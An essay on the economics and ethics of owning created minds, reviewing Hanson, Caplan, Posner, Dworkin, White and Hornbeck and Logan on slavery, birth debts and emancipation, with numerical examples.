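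Parents choose a transfer, b, to each child, measured as a fraction of the child's wage. If b is negative, the child pays the parent. The law sets a floor on b. With a floor of −1, parents may take everything the child earns. A floor of zero means children own their wages, and a positive floor gives children a claim on their parents' income.

The floor matters, or "binds", only if parents would like to go below it. For one version of the model, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt derive a formula for the transfer parents would choose without the floor. Suppose capital earns a third of output, parents care as much about consumption in old age as in middle age, and the number of children has four times the weight of either. If the children's utility has a weight of 0.2, the formula implies that parents would take about 18% of each child's wage. With a weight of 0.5, they would instead give each child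 12.5% of its wage. A law that lets children keep their earnings therefore binds only on the less devoted parents.

Schoonbroodt and Tertilt prove that if the floor never binds, the outcome is both A-efficient and P-efficient. If parents care at all about their children and the floor binds for even one generation, it is neither. To show the inefficiency, they add a few extra children who pay their parents slightly more than their siblings do. Parents have already had children up to the point where one more, on the usual terms, would leave them neither better nor worse off. An extra child who pays slightly more therefore makes the parent better off if the parent values that money more in their own hands than in the child's. When the floor binds, the parent does, since otherwise the parent would not have wanted to go below the floor. Earlier generations who care about the parent also gain,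 and later generations, including the other children, are exactly as well off as before.

This makes the change an A-improvement, whatever value one places on coming into existence. To show that it is also a P-improvement, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt have to assume that being alive is always better than never having lived. That is a strong assumption, and a factory making minds to order could easily produce some for which it is false.

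The improvement also depends on giving the extra children worse terms than their siblings. Some economists use a stricter test, Millian efficiency, under which an alternative counts as an improvement only if it treats everyone in a generation alike. When the floor is only slightly higher than parents would like, the outcome can be Millian efficient but not A-efficient. Improving on it then requires having more children and treating some of them differently. Anyone who thinks all children should start life with the same rights could reject that change and accept the smaller population.

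Schoonbroodt and Tertilt's result therefore shows that self-ownership can prevent births that would have benefited the people already alive, but it doesn't show that those births matter more than self-ownership. The model places no value on being free of a claim on one's wages, apart from what the money buys. It assumes that everyone in a generation is alike and that people work the same amount whatever share they keep, so a parent's claim can't discourage effort. It also leaves out side effects, such as pollution, that could make births too numerous. A person who thinks that nobody should begin life owing part of their income can accept all the mathematics and still think self-ownership is worth the lost births.

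Schoonbroodt and Tertilt also did not show that giving parents full rights would make everyone better off. Abolishing the floor would produce an efficient outcome, but parents treat all their children alike, so children who would have existed anyway would also have to pay. Only people already old at the time are sure to gain. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt also warn that the policy might enable child abuse, which their model leaves out.

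Schoonbroodt and Tertilt also don't claim that stronger rights for children always reduce the birth rate. The first parents to lose their claim on their children's wages have fewer children, at least if capital can readily replace labour. But later generations can afford children more easily, because they owe less to their own parents and because having more capital per worker raises their wages. Births can eventually rise above their original level and still fall short of the efficient number. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt left the question of how much the legal changes contributed to the historical fall in birth rates to future quantitative work.

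Profit-seeking factories care less about the minds they make than parents do about their children. When parents in the model don't care about their children at all, the floor binds at whatever level the law sets. Any protection for the child's wages then leads to too few births. With no protection, parents take everything, their children consume nothing, and no further generation is born. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt prove that this outcome is also A-efficient and P-efficient, so neither kind of efficiency guarantees that children keep anything. A factory would have reason to leave a mind enough power and hardware to keep working, since it would otherwise earn nothing, but no reason to leave it more.

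### Pensions and payments for births

If parents can't legally collect from their own children, the state might collect on their behalf. Many countries already have pay-as-you-go pensions, which tax today's workers to pay today's retirees. Such a system can correct the inefficiency in models where the number of children is fixed, but Schoonbroodt and Tertilt found that it can't when people choose how many children to have.

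Suppose a country has a million parents and each child will pay $100,000 in pension taxes over a working life. If one couple has another child, the extra $100,000 is shared among all the parents, so each parent's pension rises by ten cents. The couple pays to raise the child, but almost all of the pension money goes to others. Parents who care about their children may also be put off by the tax the child will pay. Even if the pension is generous enough to satisfy parents' wish for money from the next generation, so that the floor on transfers no longer binds, there will still be too few births.

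The remedy is to tie each person's pension to the number of children they raised. In the example where parents would like to take 18% of each child's wage, the state could tax wages at 18% and pay parents in proportion to the number of children they had. The result is the same as if the law let parents take the money themselves. A higher tax would do no harm in the model, because affectionate parents would give the excess back. At a tax of 30%, they would return 12% of each child's wage as gifts. France has a mild version, adding 10% to the pensions of people who have raised at least three children.

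Paying parents when the child is born works as well as a pension tied to births. The government borrows the money and later taxes the children to repay it. If the debt doubles over a generation, a $10,000 payment at birth requires $20,000 in tax from the child. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt show that, with the right payments and taxes, parents have the same choices under either policy. They add that payments at birth might be better where parents can't predict what a child will earn, because the parents get the money even if the child earns little.

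Both policies let children choose their work and where they live, but they still conflict with the tax immunity that comes with self-ownership. A child who must pay $20,000 in tax because the state paid for its birth effectively owes a birth debt to the treasury instead of to its parents.

A government could treat mind factories in the same way. It could pay the firm its $400,000 when the firm builds a mind, let the mind run its own life, and recover the money with interest by taxing what minds earn. But the insurance that makes payments at birth attractive to parents would be a problem here, because a factory, unlike parents, can choose how productive its minds will be. A firm paid $400,000 for every mind would have little reason to care whether its minds could earn the money back, so the government would have to judge each design before paying for it.

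## Who would own a created mind if efficiency decided?

A factory has to recover the cost of building a mind from what the mind does later. Hanson listed seven ways to arrange this in *How to Pay to Exist*, a post on Overcoming Bias. Each leaves the mind with different control rights and can waste some of the value the mind could have produced.

| Arrangement | What the maker gets | What the mind controls | Where value goes to waste |
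|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | Everything the mind earns, or the price of selling it | Only what the owner allows | The mind has little reason to work well |
| Debt | Fixed payments on a schedule | Its work and life while it keeps paying, though lenders may limit its spending or activities | Lenders may erase a mind that missed a payment but could have paid later |
| Stock | A share of income after certain expenses | Most decisions, though shareholders may vote on some | The mind keeps only part of what extra effort brings in |
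| Contract | Work towards an aim other than money | Whatever the contract leaves open | Courts can't enforce effort they can't observe |
| Gratitude | Payments from a mind that wants to repay | Everything | The wish to repay may be weak or fade |
| Shared goals | Progress on aims that maker and mind both have | Everything | Few makers have aims broad enough |
| Reproduction | More creatures like itself | Everything | The process favours creatures that are good at reproducing, whatever else they can do |

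Slavery, debt and stock bring in money, so any investor could use them. The other four arrangements are for makers who want something other than money. A historical society could make a mind to catalogue its archive and take the catalogue in return. This would make sense only if the society couldn't do the job as well itself and a court could tell whether the mind was doing it. A maker who relies on gratitude has to build in or teach the wish to return the favor, which raises a separate moral question. Reproduction is the usual human arrangement.

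Hanson expected makers to mix these arrangements and wouldn't say which mixture would pay best, though he doubted that slavery would dominate in the long run.

### One mind under slavery, debt and stock

The firm's case at the start assumed that a mind works equally well on any terms. Suppose instead that its effort depends on what it can keep. A new mind costs $400,000 to build and $60,000 a year to run, and lasts ten years. When it works willingly, it brings in $130,000 in a good year and $90,000 in a bad one. It will have five of each, in an unpredictable order. Leaving interest aside, it can earn $1.1 million over its life against costs of $1 million, a surplus of $100,000.

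If the firm owns the mind outright, the mind gains nothing from a good idea or an extra hour of work. If its lifetime earnings fall by $55,000 as a result, and the firm spends another $30,000 monitoring it, the firm clears $15,000.

Now suppose the mind runs its own life but starts with a birth debt of $420,000, due in ten payments of $42,000. It keeps every dollar above that, so it works as well as it can and ends up with $80,000, while the firm makes a $20,000 profit. But if the first year is bad, the mind has only $30,000 left after its running costs and can't make the payment. If the firm then erases it, the firm has spent $400,000 and collected $30,000, and nobody gets the $470,000 the mind would have earned above its running costs in the other nine years.

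The first year will be bad half the time, so a firm that enforced this schedule strictly would lose money on average. Hanson proposes adjusting payments to market conditions. The firm could ask for $54,000 in good years and $30,000 in bad ones and still collect $420,000. To do that, it must be able to tell whether a mind is earning less because the market is bad or because the mind is lazy.

If the firm held stock in the mind, it could take 90% of whatever the mind earns above its running costs. A bad year would then mean a smaller payment instead of a default. But the mind would keep only ten cents of each extra dollar, so it may ease off. If it earned $470,000 above its running costs instead of $500,000, the firm would receive $423,000 and the mind would keep $47,000.

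| Terms | Firm clears | Mind keeps | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | $15,000 | $0 | $85,000 |
| Debt, with payments adjusted to the market | $20,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
| Debt, if the firm erases the mind after a bad first year | −$370,000 | $0 | $470,000 |
| 90% income share | $23,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |

Different figures would change the ranking. If supervision were cheap and the mind worked almost as well under it, the firm might make a profit of $90,000 by owning the mind. It could make as much from a mind that runs its own life by raising the birth debt to $490,000, because the mind doesn't exist yet when the firm sets the terms and so can't object. Competition between factories wouldn't help the mind either, since it pushes up the rent on machines until even good designs have little left over.

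Hanson found it hard to object ethically to whichever mixture is most efficient. He argued that any other mixture would leave out minds that could pay for themselves or create minds that burden others. In this example, though, a law against slavery wouldn't stop the firm from building the mind, because the firm earns more from an adjustable debt. His argument applies fully only to a mind that nobody would build unless they could own it.

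The law now treats AI systems as property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain that an owner may copy, modify or destroy a system at will and keeps all the money it generates. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) defends giving an autonomous AI to its maker, if the maker is known, partly because this preserves the incentive to invest. He is writing about tools, such as a program that compiles and sells a newsletter by itself. But a maker of minds could recover its investment without owning them. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI systems as capable as people could hold property and make contracts while their makers received a share of their earnings.

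### Would most emulations be slaves?

Caplan thought Hanson badly underestimated the appeal of ownership. Reviewing *The Age of Em* at Econlib, he asked why the makers of emulations wouldn't motivate them with hunger, pain and the threat of sudden death. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that he had never ruled out slavery but saw no good reason to expect most emulations to be slaves.

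Caplan then gave five reasons to expect it. Most people wouldn't regard emulations as human, so their laws wouldn't either. Humans would choose which brains to copy and what situation each copy woke up in, and without moral or legal barriers, they would choose out of self-interest. The only selfish reason to treat workers better than slaves is ignorance of what they can do. Copying would remove that ignorance, because an employer could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and then demand as much from every other copy under threat of horrible pain. Humans would have to give up more to be kind as the number of emulations grew. Finally, emulations bred for docility would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

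Caplan also doubted that emulations would be conscious. If they weren't, enslaving them would make humans rich and hurt nobody. Hanson's principle concerns creatures that have wants, so the dispute matters for emulations only if they would in fact be conscious.

In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treated control over a worker's pain, actions and income as three separate rights and described four arrangements of them. Under full control, the owner holds all three and uses pain to force people to do work they hate, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Under mixed control, which was more common for household slaves and those with complex jobs, workers decide many details of the job, seldom suffer pain and keep some income or status. Under debt, workers owe fixed payments or a percentage of their income but mostly choose their own job and home. Under ransom, workers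 or their associates buy the rights back, often by borrowing from someone better able to collect the debt.

Hanson expected most emulations to do complex jobs, for which full control works badly. He thought mixed control or debt would suit these jobs better, and wrote that "debt should be good enough". He expected enslaving the workers to add little to either arrangement because it would hurt their motivation.

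Overcoming Bias' *Oarsman Pay Parable* explains why complexity matters. A boss who can see every rower on a galley can whip the slow ones. If he can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If he knows only when the ship arrived, winds and currents may have mattered more than effort, and the crew has little reason to row hard. Harsher punishment won't necessarily help, because even the strongest incentive can fail when the boss can't tell effort from luck.

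Workers also notice things the boss can't, such as a change in the weather or signs of pirates. To get them to act on what they notice, he has to let them gain from it. Economists call this gain an information rent. Resentful workers can do damage that nobody traces to them, and pain makes it harder to think clearly.

Caplan answered at Econlib (2016) that the research on motivating workers deals with people who are free to quit. An employer who hurts free workers soon loses them, but terror can be effective when people can't leave. His example was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. This is good evidence that frightened people can do difficult intellectual work, but one project can't show whether the scientists would have been slower without the fear.

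### What supervision cost slave owners

Barzel's model in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery* (1977) helps to test both positions. Suppose a free labourer produces $100 worth of cotton a day, eats $30 worth of food, and stops when another hour's pay is no longer worth the lost leisure. An owner loses no leisure, so he could force the same person to produce $130 worth, though the extra work would raise the food needed to $40. That leaves the owner $90 a day before paying for supervision, compared with the free labourer's $70.

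If overseers cost $15 a day, the owner has $75 left and owning the labourer pays. If they cost $25, he has only $65, and the labourer could offer more than that each day for freedom and still have something left. Barzel concluded that slavery lasted only where slaves produced more than free workers after subtracting the cost of supervision. His comparison leaves out what the lost leisure was worth to the slave, so it predicts where slavery will pay, not whether it is efficient.

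The cotton plantations fit the model. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that southern slave farms were 28% more efficient than southern free farms, a figure other historians dispute. They also found that slaves ate over 10% more calories than free people, which Barzel compared to keeping fuel in a truck. Planters could organise large gangs only with slaves, because free workers wouldn't accept gang work at the wages offered.

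Other jobs fit this pattern too. Frederick Law Olmsted, who travelled in the South in the 1850s, told of a clever man who should have earned $150 a year for the estate that owned him. One year he brought in $18 and cost $45 in medical bills. After everything else had failed, the executor offered him his freedom for about $400. He worked overtime in a tobacco factory, got some help from his brother and soon paid. But such offers also gave slaves a reason to work badly, to lower their own price. An owner could therefore gain by making it known that he would never sell slaves their freedom.

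Barzel's model makes debt look more like slavery than Hanson's packages do. A free person who owes as much as a slave could possibly produce has to work as hard as a slave to repay it. Lenders often demanded the borrower's person as security for large loans, because owning a debtor was cheaper than chasing payments. So whether debt is much better than slavery for a mind depends on the size of the debt. With a birth debt of $490,000 and at most $500,000 to pay it from, a mind may be free to choose its job, but only the best-paid job, done at full effort, would cover the debt. If it falls behind on payments, Hanson's debt arrangement allows the lender to erase the mind or sell it into slavery.

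In his survey of the history, Hanson put slaves at about 10% of the population in the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrected this to between 25% in Tennessee and 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also suggested that poor credit markets might explain why owners didn't turn their slaves into debtors, though he thought it more likely that full control was especially productive on plantations. Hansen pointed out that credit for buying slaves was well developed. But slaves may still have been unable to borrow the price of their freedom, since, as Barzel noted, a freed slave had only future earnings to offer as security.

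### When owners can copy workers

Caplan and Hanson agreed that owners treated slaves in skilled trades and cities better than field slaves. Caplan, writing at Econlib, attributed this to owners' imperfect information about how productive those slaves were, while Hanson attributed it to the complexity of their jobs. The two explanations lead to different predictions for emulations, because copying reveals what a worker can do but leaves the job just as complex.

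One plantation practice supports Caplan. Owners often gave everyone the same daily task, though some people were much stronger than others. Barzel argues that slaves would have hidden their strength if owners had matched tasks to it. The strongest often finished by two in the afternoon, while weaker ones were sometimes driven to exhaustion and occasionally died. An owner who had tested a few dozen copies of a mind could set the task at the worker's limit. For work that is easy to count, copying would therefore make full control both harsher and more profitable.

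The case of the man in the tobacco factory supports Hanson, because his owners had a good idea of what he could earn and still couldn't make him earn it. Tests on copies of a lawyer would show how well that lawyer drafts contracts, but not whether a particular client needs an unusual clause. Copies also diverge as they gain experience in different jobs. Hanson argued that most information rents in modern jobs come from circumstances of this kind, and better knowledge of a worker's general ability would not remove them.

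Human owners would find emulations harder to supervise because emulations would run so much faster than people. Peter McCluskey, a reader at Econlib, calculated that an owner who checked once a day would see a typical emulation about once every three or four years of its own time, roughly as often as shipowners once saw sailors on the longest voyages. Owners could use other emulations as overseers, but would then have to motivate the overseers.

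Caplan thought owners could avoid much of this trouble by choosing docile people to copy. Slave owners sent rebels to "breakers", who used violence to make them obey. Copying someone who already obeyed would be quicker. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would be a high priority only if rebellion were frequent and expensive, and slaves who often rebelled would be a poor investment. Owners who chose extreme docility to prevent rebellion would give up creativity and initiative. He had found no data on what buyers paid for docility, but they did pay more for slaves guaranteed not to run away, a closely related trait.

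Hanson cited personality research as evidence of a trade-off, since passive people tend to be more neurotic and less open to new ideas. But an owner who can copy without limit needs only one person who is both obedient and inventive, even if such people are rare. A factory that designed minds from scratch might not even need to find one. Hanson's reply is therefore more convincing for emulations than for the wider range of creatures his factories could make.

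Hanson observed that slaves were usually a minority and that most became slaves through war, but copying makes this history less reassuring. He conceded that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive emulation could fill a whole sector of slave labour. He had some hope for the first generation. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, he pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either expect decent treatment for their emulations or be killed against their will. But an owner who has a scan can make more copies without anyone's consent, and Hanson admitted that he couldn't promise attitudes to slavery would stay the same.

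Low wages would partly protect emulations from enslavement. A reader of *The Future of Slavery* noted that if an emulation earned only 0.1% more than it cost to run, supervision costing another 0.1% would wipe out the owner's gain. But an owner could still profit by forcing an emulation to do more work than it would if it were free.

Hanson predicted that most emulations would have short lives, which would make such force more tempting. A copy that exists for eight hours has no time to buy its freedom, so an owner would have to offer some other reward, perhaps a benefit to later copies of the same person. Caplan is probably right about short tasks whose output can be counted, if any remain after machines without minds have taken over routine work, but Hanson has the better argument about long jobs that need judgement.

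### Profit does not test whether a mind wants to exist

In *How to Pay to Exist*, Hanson wrote that a market in created minds would "enforce" his efficient-creation principle. The market would test the second condition, whether a mind can pay for itself, because a factory that kept making minds worth less than they cost would go out of business. But the factory's accounts wouldn't show whether a mind is glad to exist.

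Suppose a factory can make one of two minds. The first likes its life and would clear $15,000 for its owner. The second works out of terror, wishes it had never existed, and would clear $20,000. If there is only one machine to run them on, whoever makes the second mind can bid up to $5,000 more for it. Competition then produces the mind that fails Hanson's first condition, because that mind does better on his second condition.

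The outcome might be different if the mind could end itself whenever it liked. Its creditors would then lose whatever it still owed, so they would have a reason to prefer minds that wanted to live. But an owner can remove that option. According to *Who Should Exist?*, control goes to whoever can "squeeze the most market value" out of a mind, and the most value may come from a mind that can't end itself. Even a mind that could end itself might keep living only because its maker had given it a strong fear of death.

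Hanson could reply that misery reduces profits. By his own account, resentful workers commit sabotage and depressed ones put off customers, so in complex jobs the profit motive would probably lead owners to weed out many wretched minds. Yet he also wrote that plantation slaves plausibly produced more under threat of pain, though worse off, and that full control would probably be more efficient for some emulations' jobs. In those jobs, an owner gains by making the mind's life worse. In other jobs, a factory would spend a dollar on a mind's contentment only if it expected more than a dollar back.

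One remedy is to charge the owner for the misery, as for any other externality. With a charge of more than $5,000 on the terrified mind, the machine would go to the contented one, and a charge of more than $20,000 would make the terrified mind unprofitable even with no rival. But a mind that owns nothing can't bid to avoid its misery, so somebody else would have to estimate the right charge. An inspector could run a copy of each design and ask whether it was glad to exist, but a factory might design minds to answer yes.

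Owners would have little reason to submit to such a system voluntarily. Salib and Goldstein, who want to prevent conflict between people and AI systems, argue that a basic protection such as a right not to be deleted is zero-sum, because the owner loses what the AI gains. An owner's promise to respect that right is therefore hard to believe, whereas both sides can gain from keeping a contract. A check on whether minds want to exist would also cost owners money, so the law would have to impose it. At present, the law would protect the owner against anyone who interfered. If Caplan is right that most people would feel little sympathy for emulations, few voters would ask to change that.

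## Can efficiency choose between slavery and freedom?

The firm that weighed a contented mind against a terrified one already held the right to sell either of them. If the mind had held that right instead, the firm would have had to buy the mind's labour, and its calculation might have had a different result. So anyone who recommends ownership because it is efficient has to explain why the right should start with the maker. Economists and legal scholars debated a version of this problem, with human slavery as their test case, long before anyone raised it for manufactured minds. They disagreed about whether an efficiency standard could condemn slavery at all.

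### Posner's natural owner

*Utilitarianism, Economics and Legal Theory* (Posner, 1979) argues that laws should be judged by whether they increase wealth, measured in dollars by what people are willing to pay for something or accept to give it up. Posner thought this improved on utilitarianism, which he believed led to monstrous recommendations, such as Jeremy Bentham's proposal to end begging by enslaving beggars.

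A principle with that ambition needs to favour freedom over slavery. Posner argued that efficiency does, because the worker is the "natural owner" of the right to their own labour. Workers usually value that right more than anyone else does. If the law gave these rights to strangers, most workers would buy them back, spending money on haggling and legal fees that society could have saved by giving each worker the right in the first place.

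In the same article, Posner conceded that when a right makes up a large part of its holder's wealth, there may be no single efficient outcome until someone specifies who holds the right at the start. He imagined that A starts out as B's slave. A may be unable to afford the price B wants for the right to A's labour, so it is efficient for B to keep it. If A starts out free, B may be unwilling to pay what A would want for giving the right up, so it is efficient for A to keep it.

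### Agatha and Sir George

Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, used such a case to reply to Posner. Agatha is a gifted writer owned by Sir George. She wants to buy herself, but she can't borrow enough unless she promises to live as he would have made her live.

To see why she is stuck, suppose that Agatha's work over her working life, minus the cost of her keep, is worth $100,000 to Sir George, who decides what she writes and for how long. If she chose her own work, that figure would be $60,000. Sir George won't sell her for less than $100,000, and a bank that expects her to choose her own work will lend her at most $60,000. The bank might lend the full price if she promised to write the same books for the same hours. But then she would owe the bank everything she now produces for Sir George, and she would spend her days as she does now.

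Now suppose that Agatha starts out free. Sir George can offer her up to $100,000 for the right to her labour. She refuses, and would refuse any larger sum.

| Who holds the right at the start | Least the holder would accept | Most the other person can pay | Who holds it in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sir George | $100,000 | $60,000 | Sir George |
| Agatha | No sum is enough | $100,000 | Agatha |

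Both outcomes are stable even without legal fees or bad information. A free Agatha owns something very valuable, herself, and can refuse to sell it, while an enslaved Agatha can bid for her freedom only with the earnings from her future work. The woman beside the freight yard faced the same gap on a smaller scale.

Posner's claim is still true where supervision is expensive, as in Barzel's model. If Sir George has to spend $45,000 on overseers, owning Agatha is worth only $55,000 to him. She can offer up to $60,000, so she ends up with the right whoever starts with it. In *The economics of slavery in the ante bellum South*, Moes (1960) thought this was common. He argued that slavery in the Roman Empire declined because so many slaves bought their freedom, and that a slave will generally outbid any third party for it. Moes explained that the slaves most likely to go free were those whose talents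 an owner couldn't fully exploit with a whip. The natural-owner argument depends on how well coercion works in a particular job, and it fails where coercion is profitable, as it was on cotton plantations.

Even where Posner is right, his argument is an odd reason to oppose slavery. Suppose Agatha would have to pay Sir George at least $55,000 for her freedom, plus $2,000 in legal fees. She would then keep at most $3,000 of the $60,000 she will earn. If she starts free, she keeps it all. Under wealth maximization, the $55,000 is a transfer from one person to another, so the only objection to giving her to Sir George is the $2,000 in fees.

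### Why neither efficiency test can rank the two systems

White (2008), in *Can Economics Rank Slavery Against Free Labor In Terms of Efficiency?*, argued that neither of the standard formal tests of efficiency can rank one above the other. Markets can succeed or fail at moving resources to their highest-valued uses under either set of property rights, and welfare economics has no further standard for comparing the two sets.

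Neither the Pareto test nor the cost-benefit test can choose between slavery and freedom in Agatha's case. Freeing her without compensation makes Sir George worse off, and enslaving her makes her worse off, so neither is a Pareto improvement. The cost-benefit test allows losses if the winners could cover them, but an enslaved Agatha could pay only $60,000 towards Sir George's $100,000 loss, and Sir George could never pay a free Agatha enough to make up for enslaving her. Either system therefore counts as efficient if it is already in place. This is the reverse of Scitovsky's contradiction, in which a move in either direction could pass the cost-benefit test.

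White added that the tests are least decisive when the most is at stake. Changing who owns a parking space leaves both parties about as rich as before, so their bids stay much the same and the space probably goes to the same driver. But a person becomes rich or destitute depending on who owns them, so the bids can depend on who the owner is at the start. White concluded that ranking the two systems requires explicitly ethical criteria.

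Dworkin had made the general complaint before 1980, and Posner's 1979 article offered an answer. Posner wrote that if the starting rights are unknown, the economic theory of law explains less, but it can still describe how courts help people use and exchange whatever rights they have. That is a reasonable defence of a theory about what judges do, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to permit slavery, because the theory would describe a slaveholding society's courts equally well. Posner's fuller answer was that the theory could also generate the rights, which returns to the natural-owner argument and so depends on how profitable coercion is.

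Posner also had a moral reason for counting only the wishes that people can pay for. He compared someone who buys a $10,000 necklace with a penniless man who steals it for his girlfriend despite risking three years in prison. The thief may well get more happiness from the necklace, but the buyer pays the owner for it and probably earned the money by doing things that other people valued, whereas the thief has benefited nobody. Agatha doesn't fit this contrast, because she produces books that people pay for but has no money, since Sir George keeps it. Posner could credit her with those earnings only by assuming that they belonged to her, which is the point in dispute.

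### Measuring the gain from emancipation

Some economic historians have called American slavery efficient because enslaved people produced so much. In Econlib's *Jeff Hummel on the Wealth of Slaves and Slave Owners*, Hummel objects that when economists talk about efficiency they usually mean welfare, and that slavery could raise cotton output while lowering welfare. He grants that nobody has a precise unit for comparing gains and losses when one party is forced, but he argues that assuming slaveholders gained as much as slaves lost biases the analysis in favour of slavery.

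In *One Giant Leap*, Hornbeck and Logan (2025) try to measure the efficiency gain from ending slavery by treating the harm to enslaved people as an externality. A slaveholder keeps using more labour until one more worker would add no more value than that worker costs the slaveholder, r. The worker bears a separate cost, c, which the slaveholder has no reason to consider. In a free labour market, the employer's cost matches the worker's, because people take a job only if the pay covers their own cost of doing it. Under the model's assumptions, moving one person from slavery to free work brings a net gain of c − r.

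Their figures are annual averages for 1860, covering children as well as adults. An enslaved person produced about $60, consumed $30 of it, and the slaveholder took the other $30. A free person in southern farming earned about $40. In the main estimate, slavery cost each enslaved person $420 a year. Emancipation reduced output by $20 but reduced the cost of labour to the worker by $380, a net gain of $360. The freed person was $390 better off, including $10 more in consumption, and the slaveholder was $30 worse off.

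For four million people, the gain is $1.44 billion a year, or 35% of American GDP in 1860. DeLong (2023), in *What Does Hornbeck & Logan's $1.44 Billion "Aggregate Economic Gain" from Emancipation Really Mean?*, stresses that this figure is net of slaveholders' lost income. The gain roughly equals a year's output in the slave states.

This argument depends on the $420, which Hornbeck and Logan get from the "value of a statistical life". Economists calculate this value from the extra pay people want for dangerous work. If someone would accept an extra 1% chance of dying each year for a raise of 150% of their salary, the value is 150 times that salary. For an income of $40, that is $6,000, which would yield $420 a year at 7% interest.

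They also report smaller, less speculative figures. After emancipation, landowners had to offer freed people about two and a half times the usual pay to go back to working in gangs, and most still refused. That puts the cost of gang labour at $100 a year or more. Adding $80 for control over the rest of a person's time raises it to $180.

| How Hornbeck and Logan value the cost of enslavement | Annual cost per person | Total annual gain from emancipation | Share of 1860 GDP |
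|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for gang labour | $100 | $0.16 billion | 3.8% |
| Gang labour plus control of other hours | $180 | $0.48 billion | 12% |
| Value of life at 100 times a $40 income | $280 | $0.88 billion | 21% |
| Value of life at 150 times a $40 income | $420 | $1.44 billion | 35% |
| Value of life at 200 times a $40 income | $560 | $2.00 billion | 48% |
| Value of life at 150 times a $130 income | $1,365 | $5.22 billion | 125% |

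Their headline estimates range from 4% to 35%, equivalent to 7 to 60 years of technological progress at the pace of the time. The last row uses average income for the whole country instead of farm income in the South. This more than triples the cost of the same loss of freedom, only because it counts the people who suffer it as richer.

The price of small risks is a weak basis for valuing slavery, as Hornbeck and Logan partly concede. Nobody could pay a person $6,000 to become a slave, because a slave has little use for money. Hornbeck and Logan suggest instead imagining a population in which 13% of people are enslaved and asking what that risk is worth. They also note that many enslaved people said they would rather die than return to slavery, so the figure may be too low.

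Their result isn't true by definition, because they calculate that slavery would have been efficient if slaveholders had extracted enough to raise the average price of an enslaved person to $5,600. Their figures imply a price of about $430.

### Does the measurement answer White?

Hornbeck and Logan cite White's article and agree that comparisons of welfare are fraught, but they say they are instead measuring the value of output minus the cost of producing it. They still have to put a price on that cost. The $100 comes from freed people who could turn down gang work, and the $420 comes from workers who could turn down a dangerous job, so both prices come from people who already hold the right to their own labour.

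The same data lead to a different answer if the slaveholder starts with the right. A freed person who earned $40 a year and went on living on $30 could pay $10 a year for freedom, but the slaveholder would want $30. By this measure emancipation falls short by $20, which equals the fall in output. To pay $30, the freed person would have to keep producing $60 a year while living on $30. That means working at the plantation's pace for the plantation's rations, the same terms Agatha's bank offered her.

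Hornbeck and Logan would reject the $10 as a measure of what freedom was worth. Most enslaved people had little opportunity to buy themselves and could hardly borrow against their future earnings, so they call the lack of such sales a market failure. Better credit would have freed some people, but not those who wanted to live differently and produced less in freedom than under coercion, because no lender could recover the difference in output.

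A better argument for the larger figures comes from how economists treat free workers. When a free miner demands extra pay for a dangerous shift, economists count the danger as a cost of mining, at the price the miner puts on it. If they leave out the same kind of cost when a slave bears it, coerced labour looks cheap merely because nobody paid for the danger. This is a good reason to use the larger figures, but it treats the slave as having the miner's right to refuse, so it assigns that right before anything is measured.

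Some of the evidence doesn't depend on that assignment. People who ran away risked death for freedom while they were still legally someone else's property, which shows how badly they wanted it. But Posner's measure of wealth leaves out sacrifices that aren't made in money, such as the runaway's danger or the three years in prison served by Posner's thief. To compare the runaway's risk with the slaveholder's lost income, an economist has to convert the risk into dollars, and Hornbeck and Logan take their conversion rate from free workers.

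*The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, which models where people lived and worked in 1860, reports the effects of emancipation separately for each group. Welfare rises by roughly 1,200% for the enslaved and falls by 0.7% for free workers, and slaveholders lose all their profit from slavery. Almost anyone who reads those figures will favour emancipation, and in doing so will judge that the gain to the enslaved matters more than the losses to the other two groups. White said the ranking requires this kind of ethical judgement.

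### A mind with no earlier position

Agatha might have had savings, or a brother who could lend her money. A new mind has no property when the first decision about it comes up, so the right to its own labour would be the only thing it owned. It is therefore the extreme case of the problem White identified.

A new mind also has no earlier position from which to measure its gains and losses. Hanson's formula measures both from the status quo, which is either slavery or freedom for Agatha, but never coming into existence for a mind that nobody has built yet.

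Suppose a mind costs $40,000 to make and is otherwise like Agatha. It would produce $100,000 after running costs if its maker owned it, and $60,000 if it chose its own work. It would be glad to exist even as property, but if it were free, it would not sell itself at any price.

| What owned life is compared with | Effect on the maker | Effect on the mind | Is owned life efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
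| The mind never exists | Gains $60,000 | Gains, if existence can be a benefit | Yes |
| The mind exists and is free | Gains $100,000 | Loses more than any sum could make up | No |

In this example, the mind could exist without an owner. It could begin life with a birth debt of $45,000, which would give the maker a small profit and leave the mind $15,000 and its choice of work. A defender of ownership will say that the first row is the relevant one, because without an owner there would be no mind, but comparing owned life with no life leaves out this option. The maker needs some other argument for taking the remaining $55,000 of the mind's output and controlling its life.

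The first row has more force when ownership is the only way to cover the cost. If the same mind cost $80,000 to make, the $60,000 it would earn if free couldn't repay the maker under any contract. Before the maker starts work, the choice is between an owned mind and no mind, unless a donor helps. But once the mind is running, the maker has already spent the $80,000 and can't get it back by unmaking the mind. A court could then free the mind immediately, so the alternative to owned life becomes free life.

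The maker could fairly reply that if courts freed such minds, nobody would build the next one. That is an argument for judging the rule before anyone builds the minds, when they might still never exist. A promise of ownership can therefore bring about minds that would not otherwise exist. Whether a mind's gladness to be alive makes up for its being owned is a separate moral question from whether the maker profits.

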